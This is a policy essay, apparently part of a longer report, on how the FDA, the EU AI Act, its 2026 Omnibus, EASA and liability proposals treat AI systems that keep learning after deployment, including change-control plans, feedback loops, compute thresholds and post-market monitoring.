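- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether people or software will make the change, and whether it will reach every copy of the device or only some.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It also fixes the scores that a new version must reach.
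- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA advises makers to propose only a few specific ones that they can test. For example, a maker might retrain a model to make it more accurate or adapt it to a group of patients for whom data used to be scarce.

The FDA's example is a hypothetical camera system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient who has received an imaging drug. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to detect cancers faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. In the example, the retrained model is 20% faster and statistically as accurate as before, so the maker records the change and releases the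 new version without asking the FDA.

Later the maker wants to use a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't mention doses, and the change could affect safety, so the maker has to apply again. It would probably also have to apply again if a retrained model were faster but missed more cancers than the plan allows.

Medical evidence arrives slowly, which favours occasional updates. Suppose the plan requires a sensitivity above 88%, and the retrained software actually finds 90% of cancers. The maker then needs about 1,550 confirmed cancers to have an 80% chance of showing that the software meets the requirement with 95% confidence. If its clinics confirm ten a day, that takes about five months. Reusing the same cases to test later updates would save time, but the software might adapt to them.

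The policy also partly protects against a series of small declines. The maker must compare each modified version with both the original and the version before it. A competitor that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent must also compare it with the original, as it was before any changes under the plan.

According to the National Law Review's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance*, a plan can cover changes that software makes automatically. The FDA considers such changes more complex and suggests firm limits on how far they can go. A device that adapts continuously is therefore legally possible, but this doesn't show that anyone sells one. The camera system in the example changes in separate steps, and the maker tests each one before release.

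### Europe's exemption for planned learning

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include medical devices and software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that under Article 3 a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

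The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to these systems are not substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, an explanatory note to the Act, adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that stage.

Suppose a shop chain uses a system to rank job applicants and retrains it every year on recent applications. The exemption can cover this if the provider described the retraining in advance and set limits on, say, how much the error rate may differ between men and women. The exemption wouldn't cover using the system to choose staff for promotion as well, because that is a new purpose.

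For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. The provider therefore both sets the limits on its system's learning and judges whether they are strict enough. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice, since a broad one leaves room for more changes later. The FDA's approach is stricter on this point, because its own staff review the plan and can refuse to authorise it.

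Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If the shop chain's system ranks graduates of one college too low, the chain will hire none of them, and the next year's data will contain no evidence that the ranking was wrong. The chain could interview a few low-ranked applicants at random, but it would have to pay for interviews with people the system ranked as poor candidates. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15.

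Assessing each system separately can also miss faults that arise from how systems interact. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update that stays within the first system's approved plan makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, so the second system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

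### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale |
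| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider could argue that a system that updates its weights every day by a fixed method still has its original design, but a regulator could answer that the weights determine what the system does. No provider needs the exemption for planned learning until the high-risk rules apply, so nobody knows yet how much learning assessors will accept.

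The Omnibus also gives "AI systems that learn from their environment" their own code among those that outside assessors use to state which systems they are competent to assess. That may help a regulator find qualified assessors, but most listed uses don't require an outside assessor.

### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

The exemption in Article 43 doesn't apply to a general-purpose model itself, because the model has no single intended purpose and no first assessment to compare it with. A company that builds a recruitment tool on such a model becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess the tool. If the developer then replaces the model, the company has to work out whether its assessment already covered the change. CERRE asks for clearer guidance on such cases. If the model changed every few hours, the company would have to repeat this check each time.

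Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as documenting how they trained them. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

A 2026 opinion article in Mint, an Indian newspaper, objects that compute thresholds don't account for what a model learns later. A small model could become very capable in one field through use while staying far below any threshold. Simple arithmetic supports this. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. If the model then learns from a billion tokens a day, each year adds less than 4% to that total, and the model would take more than 400 years to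 reach the threshold.

The article's evidence that small models can improve so much is weaker because it relies on MIT's SEAL system, whose striking result came from only eight puzzles. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but someone must first notice what the model has learned. Company safety policies based on tested abilities have the same problem unless the company keeps repeating the tests.

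### Aircraft

Aviation regulators certify a design, and airlines then fly many copies of it. If each copy learned from its own flights, regulators could no longer tell from a fault in one aircraft whether the others had it. European guidance on machine learning has so far focused on models that stop learning before certification.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now turning its guidance into rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* bases this work on a 2024 concept paper, which covers AI that assists people or works with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the first proposal came out in November 2025 and that EASA planned a second for 2026, to adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning,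 meaning training with and without labelled answers. Neither term determines whether a model may keep learning in service. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a third edition of the concept paper in the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

The European Union's AI Act mostly leaves aviation to aviation regulators. Under the EU's Omnibus, new aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty on feedback loops. The exemption for planned learning is in a different part of the Act, so the aviation rules don't have to include it. They could require a new approval for every change in the weights and still be consistent with the Act.

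### Who pays for what a system learned from its user

The Mint article, by a partner at the law firm Trilegal, also proposes a rule for liability. AI developers would have to build safeguards that survive later learning, but after that they would not be liable for what customers teach their models, just as an electricity company isn't responsible for the wiring on the customer's side of the meter. A business that uses a learning model would be strictly liable, meaning that it would pay for any harm even if it took every precaution.

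Strict liability has some appeal when a customer has its own copy of a model. A hospital chooses what its copy learns from, and liability gives it a strong reason to choose carefully. An injured patient wouldn't have to prove which of thousands of updates caused the harm.

The comparison with electricity works less well when all customers share one set of weights. If one company's programmers teach a shared coding assistant a bad habit, that habit may cause harm at another company that had no part in teaching it. The developer collected the feedback, turned it into rewards and released the update, so it is not obvious where its responsibility ends.

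Even with separate copies, a customer may be unable to foresee the danger. Bach and colleagues' experiments suggest that a law firm training its copy on harmless documents could weaken the model's refusals without knowing it. The developer is much better placed to test for this problem. The proposal partly allows for this by requiring durable safeguards, but no known method fully prevents the damage. If "durable" means only as good as current methods permit, customers would bear most of the remaining risk. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, by contrast, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it was defective.

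The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that harm could come from the original training, later learning or both. It suggests requiring developers to keep detailed logs of what a model learned in use. Saved checkpoints would also help investigators find where a fault began. If a system updates every five hours and the fault persists once it appears, they can search a year of versions by testing about 11, halving the range each time. At four gigabytes per update, storing a year of changes would take about seven terabytes, which is cheap for a company of any size. But if the fault appears only sometimes, each version needs many trials. Finding the update also shows only when the model learned the behaviour, not who should pay for the harm.

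### How much monitoring already covers

Defenders of the present rules can reply that regulators don't rely only on a test before sale. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must monitor them throughout their use and report serious incidents, whichever version caused the harm. In the United States, medical device makers must document the changes they make under a plan, and the FDA recommends that they tell users about each change and the device's current performance. These duties continue to apply as the product changes, so a regulator can act when it learns something harmful without first deciding whether it has become a new product.

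Monitoring answers much of the objection that tests go out of date as a system learns, at least for harm that people notice and can trace to the system. It works less well for faults that leave no early sign. A recruitment system that slowly becomes unfair to one group may produce no complaints, because rejected applicants don't see how it ranked everyone else. Monitoring is therefore only as useful as the provider's own search for such faults is thorough. In its Omnibus, the European Union replaced a planned compulsory monitoring template with Commission guidance that includes a voluntary one. This lets providers fit the monitoring to their own systems, but it may make their reports harder to compare.

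The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative goes further and suggests continuous certification, in which regulators can watch a model's behaviour in real time. A regulator would need skilled staff and constant access to the company's systems to do this. The initiative also proposes that test reports state how long their results remain valid. It acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

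The European monitoring duties also apply only to high-risk systems. A general coding assistant probably isn't one, because writing software is not in itself a listed use. It could learn from its users to write insecure code, and that code could end up in a hospital's booking system, without these rules requiring its provider to monitor what it learned.
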